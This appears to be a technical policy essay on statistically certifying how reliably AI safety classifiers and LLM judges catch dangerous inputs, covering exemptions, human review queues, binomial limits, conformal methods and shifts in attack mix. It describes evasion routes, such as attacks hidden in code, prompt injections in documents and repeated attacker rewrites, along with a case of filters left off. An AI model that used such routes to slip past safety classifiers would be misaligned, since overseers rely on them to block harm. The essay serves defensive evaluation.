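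Finally, an operator may have too few examples of a kind of harmful content to measure the classifier's sensitivity to it. If 20 examples exist and the classifier catches all of them, the evaluator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its sensitivity is above about 86 per cent (own arithmetic). The law may also prevent developers from holding examples, which is one reason the UK draft allows assessors to exclude some questions. An operator that claims this exception should document where it searched and why it couldn't produce realistic examples.

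Developers can often write test examples themselves, so the condition that none can be obtained is hard to meet. OpenAI wrote four scenarios for biological threats that do not yet exist, turned them into six tasks, and asked testers to attempt the tasks. In early results, its safeguards detected 93.5 per cent of the key prompts. Real attackers may write different prompts, but this figure still gives more information about the safeguards than an exemption would.

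Another objection is that new attacks have the fewest examples and are often the ones a classifier is most likely to miss. Having few examples can excuse an operator from proving the classifier's sensitivity to that kind of attack, but it doesn't justify no longer trying to block those attacks or leaving known misses out of the total.

### Cases passed to a person

A classifier can also abstain, leaving an uncertain case undecided and passing it to a person. Rava and Gang study such rules. Their procedure uses two thresholds on the classifier's score. Inputs above the upper threshold go into one class, inputs at or below the lower threshold go into the other, and the rule returns an "indecision" for everything in between. The procedure tries many pairs of thresholds on labelled examples not used in training. It keeps the pairs for which there is strong enough evidence that both error rates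 are within their limits, and combines them into the rule that decides the most cases.

The error rates in this method cover only the cases that the rule decides. If C is the share of dangerous inputs that it flags and E the share that it wrongly clears, its error rate on dangerous inputs is:

E / (E + C)

The formula does not count indecisions. If a classifier never decides and passes every input to a person, both E and C are zero. Rava and Gang define 0/0 as 0, so this classifier has an error rate of zero.

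This happened in one of their experiments, which used records of 6,172 people from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would have a recorded reoffence within two years. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 random divisions of the data. With both error limits at 30 per cent, the rule left 35.5 per cent of cases undecided on average. That share rose to 64.0 per cent with limits of 25 per cent, and to 95.8 per cent with limits of 20 per cent. With the 20 per cent limits, the rule decided nothing in 570 of the 1,000 repetitions, and each of these counted as zero error.

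Rava and Gang designed their method to make as few indecisions as possible, and they report the rate of indecision next to the errors. The danger is that a regulator might adopt the error limits without the rest. Suppose a classifier flags 360 of 1,000 dangerous inputs, clears 40 and passes 600 to reviewers. It is right about 90 per cent of the dangerous inputs it decides. But the share that the whole system catches depends mostly on the reviewers (own arithmetic):

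| Reviewers catch, of 600 | System catches, of 1,000 | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 540 | 900 | 90% |
| 300 | 660 | 66% |
| 0 | 360 | 36% |

A case passed to a human reviewer should therefore count as caught only if the reviewer catches it before the harmful answer reaches the user. If the system releases the answer while the case waits in a queue, the case is a miss. OpenAI's newer safeguards for GPT-5.6 avoid this problem for some high-risk uses, though with an automatic second check instead of a human one. When the model's internal activity suggests a harmful answer, the system pauses the text until that check is complete.

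To justify abstention, an operator would need to measure how many dangerous cases its reviewers catch at their normal workload, for example by adding known cases to the queue. The strongest objection to abstention is the workload it creates. In Rava and Gang's simulation with two bell curves 2 standard deviations apart and error limits of 10 per cent, a rule based on the exact curves leaves 19.4 per cent of cases undecided. Their procedure, which learns from 1,000 training and 1,000 calibration examples, leaves 42.2 per cent. Even at the lower rate, a system that receives 999,000 harmless inputs a month would send more than 190,000 of them to reviewers, and only about one in every 1,000 inputs they read would be dangerous (own arithmetic). Reviewers who see dangerous inputs so rarely would probably miss some of them.

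### When the exempt kind grows

Both kinds of waiver become more dangerous when the traffic changes. Rava and Gang's guarantee still holds if only prevalence changes, but not if a growing share of the dangerous requests is ambiguous. Even if the error rate among decided cases stays low, more of the dangerous requests then go to the reviewers.

With a plain exemption, the exempt kind of input may go unmonitored. In the example above, this kind made up 60 of 1,000 dangerous inputs, or 6 per cent, and the classifier missed all of them. Suppose its share grows to 30 per cent and the classifier performs as well as before on the rest. The classifier catches about 670 of the other 700, so its reported sensitivity, which excludes the exempt kind, is still 95.7 per cent. Its overall sensitivity is 67 per cent, and misses have risen from 100 to 330 per 1,000 (own arithmetic).

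Writing e for the exempt share of dangerous inputs, r for the reported sensitivity on the others, and b for the share of exempt inputs that another safeguard catches:

overall sensitivity = (1 − e)r + eb

The reported figure r contains no information about e. An exempt kind of input is also likely to become more common, since attackers who learn of the exception have good reason to use it. If its share of dangerous inputs grew by half each quarter, it would go from 6 to 30 per cent in a year.

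### Conditions for an honest exception

The examples suggest that an operator should first have to fix the exception before it sees the results, and define it by features that a person can recognise without knowing what the classifier missed. Suppose that the 60 misses all contain computer code. "Dangerous requests that contain code" is an acceptable definition, but it may cover 200 inputs, of which the classifier catches 140. Exempting all 200 leaves 760 catches out of 800, which is exactly 95 per cent (own arithmetic). The classifier still passes, but the operator now has to admit that it exempted a fifth of the dangerous inputs instead of 6 per cent. Labellers who can't see the classifier's scores should check the definition by applying it to a new sample.

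The operator must report the exempt share together with the sensitivity, and the rule should cap that share. By the formula above, if the minimum for non-exempt inputs is 95 per cent, and the regulator wants at least 90 per cent overall even if every exempt input gets through, the exempt share can't exceed 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent. A share of 30 per cent would be far above this cap. Estimating the share from past flags would understate it, so people have to label a random sample that includes unflagged traffic.

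If an operator names the safeguard that is supposed to cover an exempt kind of input, others can check whether it does. If 30 per cent of harmful inputs are exempt and the reported sensitivity on the rest is 95.7 per cent, the other safeguard would have to catch about 77 per cent of the exempt inputs to keep overall sensitivity at 90 per cent (own arithmetic). An operator who can name the safeguard but doesn't know its catch rate should count the exempt inputs as misses.

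An exception also needs an expiry date, because the reasons for it can disappear. A better classifier may learn to recognise the exempt kind of content, or enough examples may turn up to measure it. With the quarterly growth described above, the exempt share would be 9 per cent at a review after three months and 30 per cent at a review after a year.

Anthropic's vetting program satisfies several of these conditions. It defines exceptions by user and type of work, and Anthropic monitors the people it approves and can withdraw their access. But a limit of 75 users does not limit the share of dangerous requests they send, and the program's public description gives neither that share nor a fixed term for approvals.

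An undeclared exception can fail nearly all of the conditions at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one from Anthropic's August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, often without screening that could have stopped a malicious applicant. The setting that turned off the blocking also stopped flagged conversations from being recorded, so no second safeguard could find them.

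Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts. The search marked 1,197 as high risk, nearly all from its own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. There may well have been no harm, but Anthropic had not considered these platforms at all in its February risk report. A sensitivity measured on ordinary users would have been accurate for those users but would not have covered the other 133 million exchanges.

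Strict conditions can keep a useful classifier out of service. The classifier in the first example stops 900 of 1,000 dangerous inputs. If the regulator forbids deployment because the operator can't show that the exempt share is under the cap, all 1,000 may get through. Small operators would suffer most, because labelling a random sample is expensive when dangerous inputs are rare.

A regulator could avoid that outcome by lowering the overall minimum to 90 per cent and allowing no exceptions. The classifier could then run with an accurate sensitivity figure. But a lower minimum relaxes the standard for inputs the classifier can recognise. If the coded slang went out of fashion, the classifier could start missing a tenth of ordinary dangerous requests and still pass. It works better to set two minimums, 95 per cent for the kinds of harmful input the classifier can detect and 90 per cent for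 all harmful inputs. An operator that can't yet meet the second could receive a short-term licence to deploy while it collects the missing evidence, provided it publishes the shortfall. For content such as instructions for a biological weapon, where one miss may be catastrophic, even a small exempt share may be too much, and the operator may have to restrict the model instead.

Operators can sometimes reduce the need for an exception by making false alarms less disruptive. OpenAI admits that its stricter cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 inconvenience legitimate users. It lets people in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model, so a legitimate tester still gets some help without the stronger model answering a criminal who sends the same prompt.

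## Certifying sensitivity on a fixed sample

Once the requirement and its exceptions are settled, an evaluator can test a classifier against the minimum. Suppose the rule demands a sensitivity of at least 95 per cent, which allows a miss rate of at most 5 per cent, and asks for 95 per cent confidence. The evaluator then takes these steps:

1. Freeze the classifier and its threshold.
2. Draw n dangerous inputs at random from the test population.
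3. Run the classifier on them and count the misses, k.
4. Compute an upper limit, U, on the miss rate in the whole population.
5. Issue the certificate if U is no higher than 5 per cent.

### The exact binomial limit

The fourth step uses a formula that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the inputs are independent draws from one population, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. U is the miss rate at which a count of k or fewer would occur with probability δ, which is 5 per cent for 95 per cent confidence:

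Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs from n. At any miss rate above U, k or fewer misses would be even less likely. A spreadsheet can compute U as BETA.INV(1 − δ, k + 1, n − k).

With no misses, the formula shrinks to (1 − U)ⁿ = δ. A classifier that misses 5 per cent of dangerous inputs gets through 58 of them without a miss 5.1 per cent of the time, and through 59 of them 4.8 per cent of the time. The smallest sample that can certify 95 per cent sensitivity is therefore 59 dangerous inputs, all of them caught. For 99 per cent sensitivity it is 299. Each miss raises the number (own arithmetic):

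| Misses in the sample | Dangerous inputs needed for 95% sensitivity | Dangerous inputs needed for 99% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |
| 9 | 311 | 1,568 |

The smallest sample is rarely a good choice, because good classifiers often fail on it. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 98 per cent catches all 59 inputs only about 30 per cent of the time. If the test uses 311 inputs and allows up to nine misses, the same classifier passes about 90 per cent of the time (own arithmetic).

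The 95 per cent confidence applies to the procedure, not to any particular classifier that passes. If 100 developers each submitted a classifier just short of the minimum, about five would be certified, all wrongly. A regulator that sees many weak candidates should ask for more than 95 per cent confidence.

Cruder formulas than the exact binomial limit need far more data. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared several limits on tasks such as extracting names from text, where an answer can be partly right. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, a limit based on Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 at strict targets, one that accounts for variance (empirical Bernstein) certified 72, and a method based on sequential betting certified 80. The difference is even larger for a classifier that either catches an input or misses it, because the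 exact binomial limit can then be used. With no misses, certifying 95 per cent sensitivity at 95 per cent confidence requires 738 dangerous inputs with Kotte's Hoeffding formula and 174 with the Bernstein formula (own arithmetic).

### Finding the dangerous inputs

If 1 in 10,000 inputs is dangerous, finding 59 dangerous inputs in random traffic takes 590,000 labels on average. At 30 seconds per label, that is about 4,900 hours, or nearly three years of work for one person. Finding the 299 inputs needed for a 99 per cent certificate would take almost 3 million labels (own arithmetic).

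Evaluators therefore collect dangerous inputs in other ways, and the collection method determines the mix of inputs. For *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) needed examples of chatbots leaking their confidential instructions. They took 300 examples (180 leaks) from a public dataset and generated another 196 (87 leaks) with a testing tool called Promptfoo. About 44 per cent of the generated tests tried to extract the instructions and about 41 per cent tried to hijack the model. Those shares come from the tool's settings, so there is no reason to expect real attacks to match them.

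To test detection of answers that disclose personal data, the same team used BeaverTails, a public collection. They kept safe answers and answers labelled as privacy violations, discarded those with only other kinds of harm, and balanced the two classes at 1,500 examples each. A certificate computed from the 1,500 violations applies only to the mix of violations in that collection.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

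The obvious way to set a threshold on a classifier's score is to let exactly 5 per cent of the dangerous sample through, but this often lets through more than 5 per cent of dangerous content in the population. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points from two bell curves with means 2 standard deviations apart. In each dataset they chose the threshold that just kept the more serious error within 5 per cent in the sample. Only about half of these thresholds kept this error within 5 per cent in the population. Splitting the sample into five parts and averaging the error over them (cross-validation) did no better.

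The result isn't surprising. A sample contains slightly too many easy inputs about as often as it contains slightly too few, and a threshold with no margin fails in the first case. Tong and colleagues' remedy is to calculate the margin exactly. Their rule limits errors above the threshold, so for misses, which lie below it, the rule has to be turned round. The operator sorts the scores of n dangerous inputs that played no part in training, from the lowest, t(1), to the highest, t(n). A threshold at t(j) misses the j − 1 inputs below it. With α for the allowed miss rate, the operator chooses the largest j for which

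Σ (i = 0 to j − 1) C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ

The left side is an upper bound on the chance that the true miss rate exceeds α. With 200 dangerous inputs and both α and δ at 5 per cent, the bound is 2.6 per cent if the threshold is set at the fifth-lowest score and 6.2 per cent if it is set at the sixth-lowest (own arithmetic). The fifth-lowest score is therefore the highest threshold that keeps the bound within δ, and with it the classifier misses four of the 200 inputs.

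This rule is the binomial certificate worked backwards, and it needs the same minimum of 59 inputs. At 90 per cent confidence, 45 are enough for the same miss rate. (Tong and colleagues swap this figure with the 29 needed for a 10 per cent miss rate at 95 per cent confidence.) The rule assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution and works with any classifier that produces a score. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) still use it for multi-dimensional arrays in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*.

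Tong and colleagues also applied the rule to forecasts of mass killings by states, using data in which only 60 of 6,365 observations came before the start of a mass killing. The procedure uses half of these 60 to train the score and the other 30 to set the threshold. With 30 examples and 90 per cent confidence, no threshold can be certified to have a miss rate below about 7.4 per cent (own arithmetic). The researchers suggested accepting a much higher miss rate, up to 20 per cent, to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 40 per cent.

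### Guarantees on average

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee in exchange for a higher threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, designed it for any bounded loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. Misses qualify, since lowering the threshold never adds one. If k(t) is the number of misses in the sample at threshold t, the operator chooses the highest t for which

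(k(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next dangerous input as a miss. With 200 inputs and α at 5 per cent, the formula permits nine misses, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If the next dangerous input and the 200 in the sample are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank among the 201. The classifier misses it only if its score is among the ten lowest, and the chance of that is 10/201, or just under 5 per cent.

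That chance is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. For the one sample actually drawn, the true miss rate may be well above 5 per cent. The two rules compare as follows for 200 dangerous inputs with continuous scores (own arithmetic; the last row uses the earlier bell-curve model with means 4 standard deviations apart):

| | Conformal risk control | Order-statistic rule at 95% confidence |
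|---|---|---|
| Misses permitted in the sample | 9 | 4 |
| True miss rate, averaged over samples | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | 45% | 2.6% |
| False-alarm rate at the average miss rate | 0.9% | 2.1% |

With conformal risk control, one sample in 20 would leave a true miss rate above 7.7 per cent. Experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues show a similar spread. They used 1,000 images of the gut to choose a threshold for a program that marks polyps, and another 781 to check it. The target was to miss no more than 10 per cent of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random divisions of the images, the miss rate averaged 9.87 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, about 45 per cent of the divisions were above the target (own arithmetic), though some of this spread comes from the limited number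 of images used for checking.

An average guarantee can suit someone responsible for a very large number of separately calibrated systems, because miss rates above the target in some are offset by miss rates below it in others. An operator with one classifier and one sample has no other systems to offset a high miss rate. A requirement that states a confidence level, as the earlier sections recommended, needs the stricter rule, even though it more than doubles the false alarms in this example.

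Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Risk Training* that making either kind of adjustment after training can worsen performance, because the model learns nothing from it. For example, a tumour detector adjusted to a strict miss rate may mark large areas of healthy tissue. They instead run the adjustment repeatedly during training, on part of each batch of data, so that the model learns to keep false alarms low at the required miss rate. Setting the final threshold still requires examples not used in training.

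Conformal risk control also depends on the losses moving in only one direction as the setting changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the loss can exceed the target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains that when losses only fall, adding one more example can't shift the chosen setting in a harmful direction, and the guarantee comes from this stability. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) analyses an example without the condition, in which every setting but the last has a true miss rate p above the limit α. With m such settings, the required sample grows roughly as log m / (p − α)². For 1,000 settings with miss rates of 8 per cent and a limit of 5 per cent, that is on the order of 7,700 dangerous inputs (own arithmetic). With fewer, one of the bad settings may look acceptable by chance and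 be chosen.

### Choosing among many candidates

Operators face this problem whenever they choose between options that have no natural order, such as 20 versions of a prompt. Suppose each version has a true miss rate of 5 per cent, just too high to certify, and the operator tests all of them on 200 dangerous inputs. Each version has a 2.6 per cent chance of missing four or fewer, which is enough to pass. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version passed would be about 41 per cent (own arithmetic).

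Learn-then-Test, a method that Angelopoulos and other statisticians published in 2021, corrects for the number of attempts. For each of N candidates, the operator calculates how likely its number of misses, k, or a lower one, would be if its true miss rate were exactly α:

p = Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

In the simplest version, called the Bonferroni correction, the operator keeps the candidates for which p is at most δ/N. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate kept is within the limit, so the operator can choose among them by any criterion, such as the fewest false alarms. With 20 candidates, the correction reduces the permitted misses on 200 dangerous inputs from four to two and raises the smallest usable sample from 59 to 117 (own arithmetic).

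When the candidates do have a natural order, the operator can avoid this penalty. Kotte describes a procedure that tests thresholds in order from the most cautious, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which has probability at most δ.

Jawad and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to choose prompts for language models that act as judges. Such a judge takes a policy and an input and outputs either BLOCK or ALLOW. Many hosted models don't expose the probabilities behind that output, so there is no score on which to set a threshold. The team generated 20 candidate prompts from training data, tested them on a separate certification sample, and selected the certified prompt that let through the most harmless inputs. They set the confidence at 90 per cent and tried limits of 10, 20 and 30 per cent on the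 share of attacks missed.

On BIPIA, a set of documents with hidden instructions to the model, the original prompt missed 60 per cent of attacks when GPT-4o mini was the judge. A prompt certified at the 10 per cent limit missed 6 per cent on the final test. It let 84 per cent of harmless documents through, compared with 90 per cent for the original prompt. Across two judges, two datasets of attacks and three limits, the method certified no prompt in four of the 12 settings, partly because the samples were small. The smaller dataset, Deepset, had 149 attacks for certification, and a prompt could miss at most five of them, or 3.4 per cent, to be certified at the 10 per cent limit. A single prompt fixed in advance could have missed nine and still been certified. At the 5 per cent limit, a candidate could miss at most one (own arithmetic).

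The team also built a method that writes new prompts in response to earlier test results. Normally this would invalidate the certificate, because each new prompt would depend on the certification sample. The method therefore releases as little information about that sample as possible. If the limit computed on the training data is more cautious than the one computed on the certification sample, the search receives only that fact. Otherwise it receives a rounded figure and uses up part of a fixed budget, and it ends when the budget runs out. This method found a certified prompt in all 12 settings, but sometimes the prompt blocked many harmless documents. At the 10 per cent limit on BIPIA, the prompt chosen for GPT-4o mini missed only 2 per cent of attacks but blocked 42 per cent of harmless documents.

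All the certified prompts stayed within their limits on the final test, although the Deepset test had only 55 attacks. Repeating the adaptive method on 50 new divisions of BIPIA gave stronger evidence. It certified a prompt 49 times at the 20 per cent limit and 50 times at the 30 per cent limit, and every certified prompt met its limit on the test part. The average miss rates were 9 and 15 per cent respectively. All the divisions came from one pool of documents, so the results confirm the statistics but do not show how the judge would handle other attacks.

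The certificates cover one attempt per attack. Jawad and colleagues also let a simulated attacker rewrite each of 30 attacks up to 100 times and counted a success if any version got through. Two uncertified prompts from ordinary optimisers let 80 per cent of the attacks through, one by the 40th version and the other by the 100th. The adaptive method's prompt for the 10 per cent limit let through no more than 7 per cent, although its certificate didn't guarantee this. If a judge had an independent 2 per cent chance of missing each version, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed about 87 per cent of the time (own arithmetic).

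### What skipping the certificate costs

In *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift*, Pande and Zeng (2026) measured how often choices made without a certificate fail. They generated artificial transactions, of which 3 or 7 per cent were fraudulent, and shortlisted ten simple fraud-detection rules. An operator can choose any of the 385 combinations of one to four rules and flag each transaction that matches at least one rule in the combination. Each combination had to meet a minimum precision (60 or 75 per cent) or a minimum sensitivity (30 or 50 per cent).

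One policy chose the combination that looked best on a validation sample among those that met the minimum there. The other accepted only combinations whose exact binomial limit met the minimum after a Bonferroni correction for all 385. Pande and Zeng then checked the choices on 100,000 new transactions from the same unchanged population:

| Validation sample | Policy | Found a combination to deploy | Deployed combinations below the minimum | All cases that ended with a compliant combination |
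|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Best in sample | 97.5% | 20.6% | 78.3% |
| 1,500 | Certificate | 61.3% | 0% | 61.3% |
| 15,000 | Best in sample | 96.7% | 9.9% | 88.2% |
| 15,000 | Certificate | 90.2% | 0% | 90.2% |
| 150,000 | Best in sample | 95.9% | 4.5% | 92.4% |
| 150,000 | Certificate | 92.5% | 0% | 92.5% |

When the operator chose the combination that performed best on a sample of 1,500 transactions, a fifth of the deployed combinations fell below the minimum sensitivity on average, and up to 90 per cent did in the worst setting. They failed because the operator chose and judged them on the same data, not because anything had changed between the validation sample and the test.

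The certificate prevented these failures but also rejected many combinations that would have complied. In the smallest sample, the uncertified policy produced a compliant result more often than the certified one, by 17 percentage points. An operator could reasonably prefer the uncertified policy if having no fraud rules would be worse than having slightly weak ones. For dangerous content, refusing to certify is often the better choice, particularly if the operator can keep a model offline while collecting more examples. With ten times the data, the certified policy had fewer failures and produced compliant results more often than the uncertified one.

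There were no violations, which suggests that the correction is stricter than necessary here, since it treats 385 heavily overlapping combinations as separate chances to fail. The data are artificial and come from generators the researchers designed, so the percentages don't carry over to real fraud. The underlying mechanism still applies, because it depends only on chance variation in the sample.

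### A minimum that failed on a rare class

Certifying each class separately is much harder for rare classes. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested a system that reads the facts of cases before the European Court of Human Rights and predicts whether the Court found a violation. The system decides the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to a lawyer. The Court had found a violation in 89.8 per cent of the 1,000 cases, so the rare class was "no violation".

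Saka chose a separate confidence threshold for each outcome, aiming for an error rate of at most 5 per cent among the decided cases in each class, and used exact binomial limits at 95 per cent confidence. He repeated the procedure on 200 random divisions of the cases into halves, one for calibration and one for testing. The system decided 14 per cent of the cases and was right about 96.8 per cent of those. The error rate for the common class exceeded the limit in 1.5 per cent of the divisions, well under the 5 per cent that the confidence level permits, but the rate for the rare class exceeded it in 46 per cent, which could not be seen from the overall accuracy.

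Saka attributes the failure to the small number of rare cases, which he puts at about 75 per half, although a tenth of 500 is nearer 50. Scarcity alone can't explain it, because a sound procedure doesn't certify from too few examples. A 5 per cent limit requires at least 59 cases, even with no errors, so with about 50 the procedure should almost always have left the rare class to the lawyers.

Two other causes seem more likely. Saka's procedure searched for the thresholds that decided the most cases, and such a search needs a correction like the one in Learn-then-Test. The test halves were also small. If the system decided ten rare cases and got one wrong, the measured error was 10 per cent whatever the true rate. The limit may also be wrong. Saka writes that 25 cases with no errors give an upper limit of 7 per cent, but the exact figure at 95 per cent confidence is 11 per cent (own arithmetic).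 A regulator that sets a minimum sensitivity for each kind of dangerous content should therefore expect many honest evaluations to end without a certificate, and should be suspicious of any certificate based on fewer than 59 examples of that kind.

### The assumptions behind the certificate

The formulas are exact only under several assumptions, and most of them can fail while the population stays the same.

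The examples have to be independent draws. Suppose an evaluator writes ten dangerous prompts and has a language model paraphrase them until there are 59. If the classifier treats all paraphrases of a prompt alike, the sample contains only ten independent examples. Catching all of them shows a sensitivity above about 74 per cent, rather than the 95 per cent that 59 independent examples would show (own arithmetic). Jawad and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data, but paraphrases and attacks built from a common template are harder to find.

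The labels have to be correct, and the earlier problem of harmless inputs labelled as dangerous becomes much worse when dangerous inputs are rare. In some of Pande and Zeng's datasets, 3 per cent of transactions are fraudulent and each label has a 5 per cent chance of being flipped. About 63 per cent of the transactions labelled as fraud are then legitimate, and a perfect detector would have a measured sensitivity of 37 per cent (own arithmetic). At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, labellers who wrongly call one harmless input in 1,000 dangerous would produce about ten false examples for each real one. Someone therefore has to recheck every input labelled "dangerous" before it enters the sample.

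Mislabelling dangerous inputs as harmless is more harmful than the reverse, because it can produce a false certificate. Suppose a classifier flags 930 of 1,000 dangerous inputs, and labellers overlook 40 of the 70 it misses, perhaps because both miss the same coded language. Those 40 drop out of the sample, so the classifier appears to catch 930 of 960. The upper limit on its miss rate is then about 4.2 per cent, and it passes a 95 per cent minimum despite catching only 93 per cent of the dangerous inputs (own arithmetic). A larger sample would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure. The risk is greatest when a language model similar to the classifier supplies the labels.

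The sample also has to be new to the classifier. Pande and Zeng's results show what happens when an operator selects on the sample, and repairing a classifier on it is worse. Suppose a classifier misses 20 of 200 dangerous inputs. The developers study those 20, add rules that catch their exact wordings, and rerun the test without a miss. The formula now gives a sensitivity of at least 98.5 per cent, while the true sensitivity may still be close to 90 per cent (own arithmetic). This can happen without dishonesty, because developers improve a classifier by studying its misses. They can keep the old sample for development, but the certificate needs a new sample or a procedure that limits what the developers learn from each test.

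Finally, the certificate assumes that the test examples and the inputs the classifier receives later are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them wouldn't change their joint probability. An evaluator can check the other assumptions with a second set of labels, a search for near-duplicates and a record of who has seen the sample. But the evaluator can't check exchangeability with later inputs at the time of the test, because those inputs don't exist yet.

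## How a change in the mix breaks the certificate

Later inputs can differ from the test examples even if the evaluator has seen every type before, because the proportions of those types can change.

Suppose the dangerous inputs to a classifier come in three kinds: plain requests in English, requests in other languages, and requests hidden in computer code. If N(k) of the N dangerous inputs belong to kind k and the classifier catches c(k) of them, its overall sensitivity is

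s = Σ c(k) / N = Σ [N(k) / N] × [c(k) / N(k)] = Σ w(k) s(k)

where w(k) is the share of kind k among the dangerous inputs and s(k) is the classifier's sensitivity to that kind. Overall sensitivity is therefore a weighted average, and the weights come from the people who send the inputs. The table shows what happens to 1,000 dangerous inputs when the weights change between March and September (own arithmetic).

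| Kind | Sensitivity | Share in March | Caught in March | Share in September | Caught in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 99% | 80% | 792 | 50% | 495 |
| Other languages | 92% | 15% | 138 | 20% | 184 |
| Hidden in code | 60% | 5% | 30 | 30% | 180 |
| All | | 100% | 960 | 100% | 859 |

In March, an evaluator draws 2,000 dangerous inputs at random and the classifier misses 80. The upper limit on the miss rate is about 4.8 per cent, so the evaluator certifies a sensitivity of at least 95 per cent. By September, sensitivity has fallen to 85.9 per cent, and misses have risen from 40 to 141 per 1,000. The classifier is unchanged and handles each kind of dangerous input as well as before, but the mix of kinds has changed. The certificate is still true of the March population, so the evaluator made no mistake.

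A much smaller change would have been enough. Each percentage point of requests that moves from plain English to code lowers overall sensitivity by 0.39 points, the difference between 99 and 60 per cent divided by 100. Sensitivity falls below 95 per cent once the share hidden in code passes about 7.6 per cent. Requests in other languages matter far less, because the classifier handles them nearly as well as English. Their share would have to grow from 15 to more than 29 per cent to bring sensitivity below 95 per cent. A change in the mix can also raise sensitivity. If plain English requests replaced all those hidden in code, it would rise to about 98 per cent (own arithmetic).

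*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) examines failures of this type in a detector of AI-generated images. The fakes came from seven image generators, and the researchers set one threshold for all of them, aiming for an error rate of at most 20 per cent among the images the system accepted. At that threshold, the rate of accepted fakes was 0 to 2 per cent for the generators BigGAN and GLIDE, but 23 to 30 per cent for Midjourney and VQDM. The researchers then repeated the test 100 times, holding out different generators each time. The system never exceeded the limit when the test images included at most one of the three hardest generators. With two, it exceeded the limit in 21 per cent of runs, and with all three, in every run. The result could be predicted almost entirely from the list of generators in the test, whereas bad luck in sampling would have spread the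 failures across all the runs.

### When only prevalence changes

A pure change in prevalence leaves every share w(k), and therefore sensitivity, unchanged. But it changes precision, and the operator's response to that can lower sensitivity. If prevalence falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent, moderators who used to find one real case in every three flags now find one in about 20, and they have good reason to ask for a higher threshold.

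In the bell-curve model from earlier sections, if a classifier has a sensitivity of 96 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, its mean scores for harmful and harmless content are about 3.8 standard deviations apart. To restore the old precision at the new prevalence, the operator would have to lower the sensitivity to about 81 per cent (own arithmetic).

Some published advice encourages this adjustment. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images and recommends, with good reason, that practitioners derive their thresholds from their own prevalence. If 1 per cent of images are synthetic, one detector has a precision of 56.5 per cent and a combination of several detectors only 12.8 per cent, because the combination's false-alarm rate is 9.4 times higher. The advice suits an operator whose main concern is reviewers' time, but an operator that must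 meet a minimum sensitivity needs a new certificate after each such adjustment, as it would for a new system.

The adjustment had a similar drawback in the *Available Guardrails* experiment with out-of-scope requests. Correcting for the exact new proportions raised precision from 0.753 to 0.935, but the corrected system answered only 45.5 per cent of requests.

An evaluator can reduce the pressure by publishing precision for several prevalences in advance, so that a later fall in precision doesn't surprise anyone. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), does this for prevalences of 1, 5 and 10 per cent. It calculates precision from the lower confidence limit for sensitivity and the upper limit for the false-alarm rate, so the figure is cautious even where the auditors saw no false alarms.

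Prevalence may rarely change alone. After a poisoning case makes the news, many of the new requests may come from people who are merely curious and phrase their questions more vaguely than a determined poisoner would. The number of dangerous requests then rises, but the mix changes too, so an operator who assumed that only prevalence had changed would overestimate sensitivity.

### New kinds and new rules

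A new kind of attack adds a term to the sum that the test sample did not contain. If the classifier misses every input of the new kind, and the new kind makes up a share q of dangerous inputs, overall sensitivity becomes

s = 0.96 × (1 − q)

This falls below 95 per cent once q exceeds 1 − 0.95/0.96, or about 1 per cent. If the classifier catches half of the new inputs, q can reach about 2.2 per cent before this happens. Even a classifier that catches 99 per cent of the familiar inputs falls below the minimum once q exceeds 4 per cent, if it misses all the new ones (own arithmetic).

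Suppose the new attack starts at 0.1 per cent of dangerous inputs and its share doubles every month. After three months its share is 0.8 per cent and the classifier still meets the minimum. A month later the classifier falls below the minimum, and after seven months its sensitivity is below 84 per cent (own arithmetic). An annual test could detect the failure months after it began.

When the mix of familiar kinds of harmful content changes, operators can recalculate the average sensitivity if they know the new shares and the classifier's sensitivity to each kind. They can't do this for a new kind, because nobody has measured the classifier's sensitivity to it. Until someone collects and labels examples, the cautious assumption is that the classifier misses all content of that kind.

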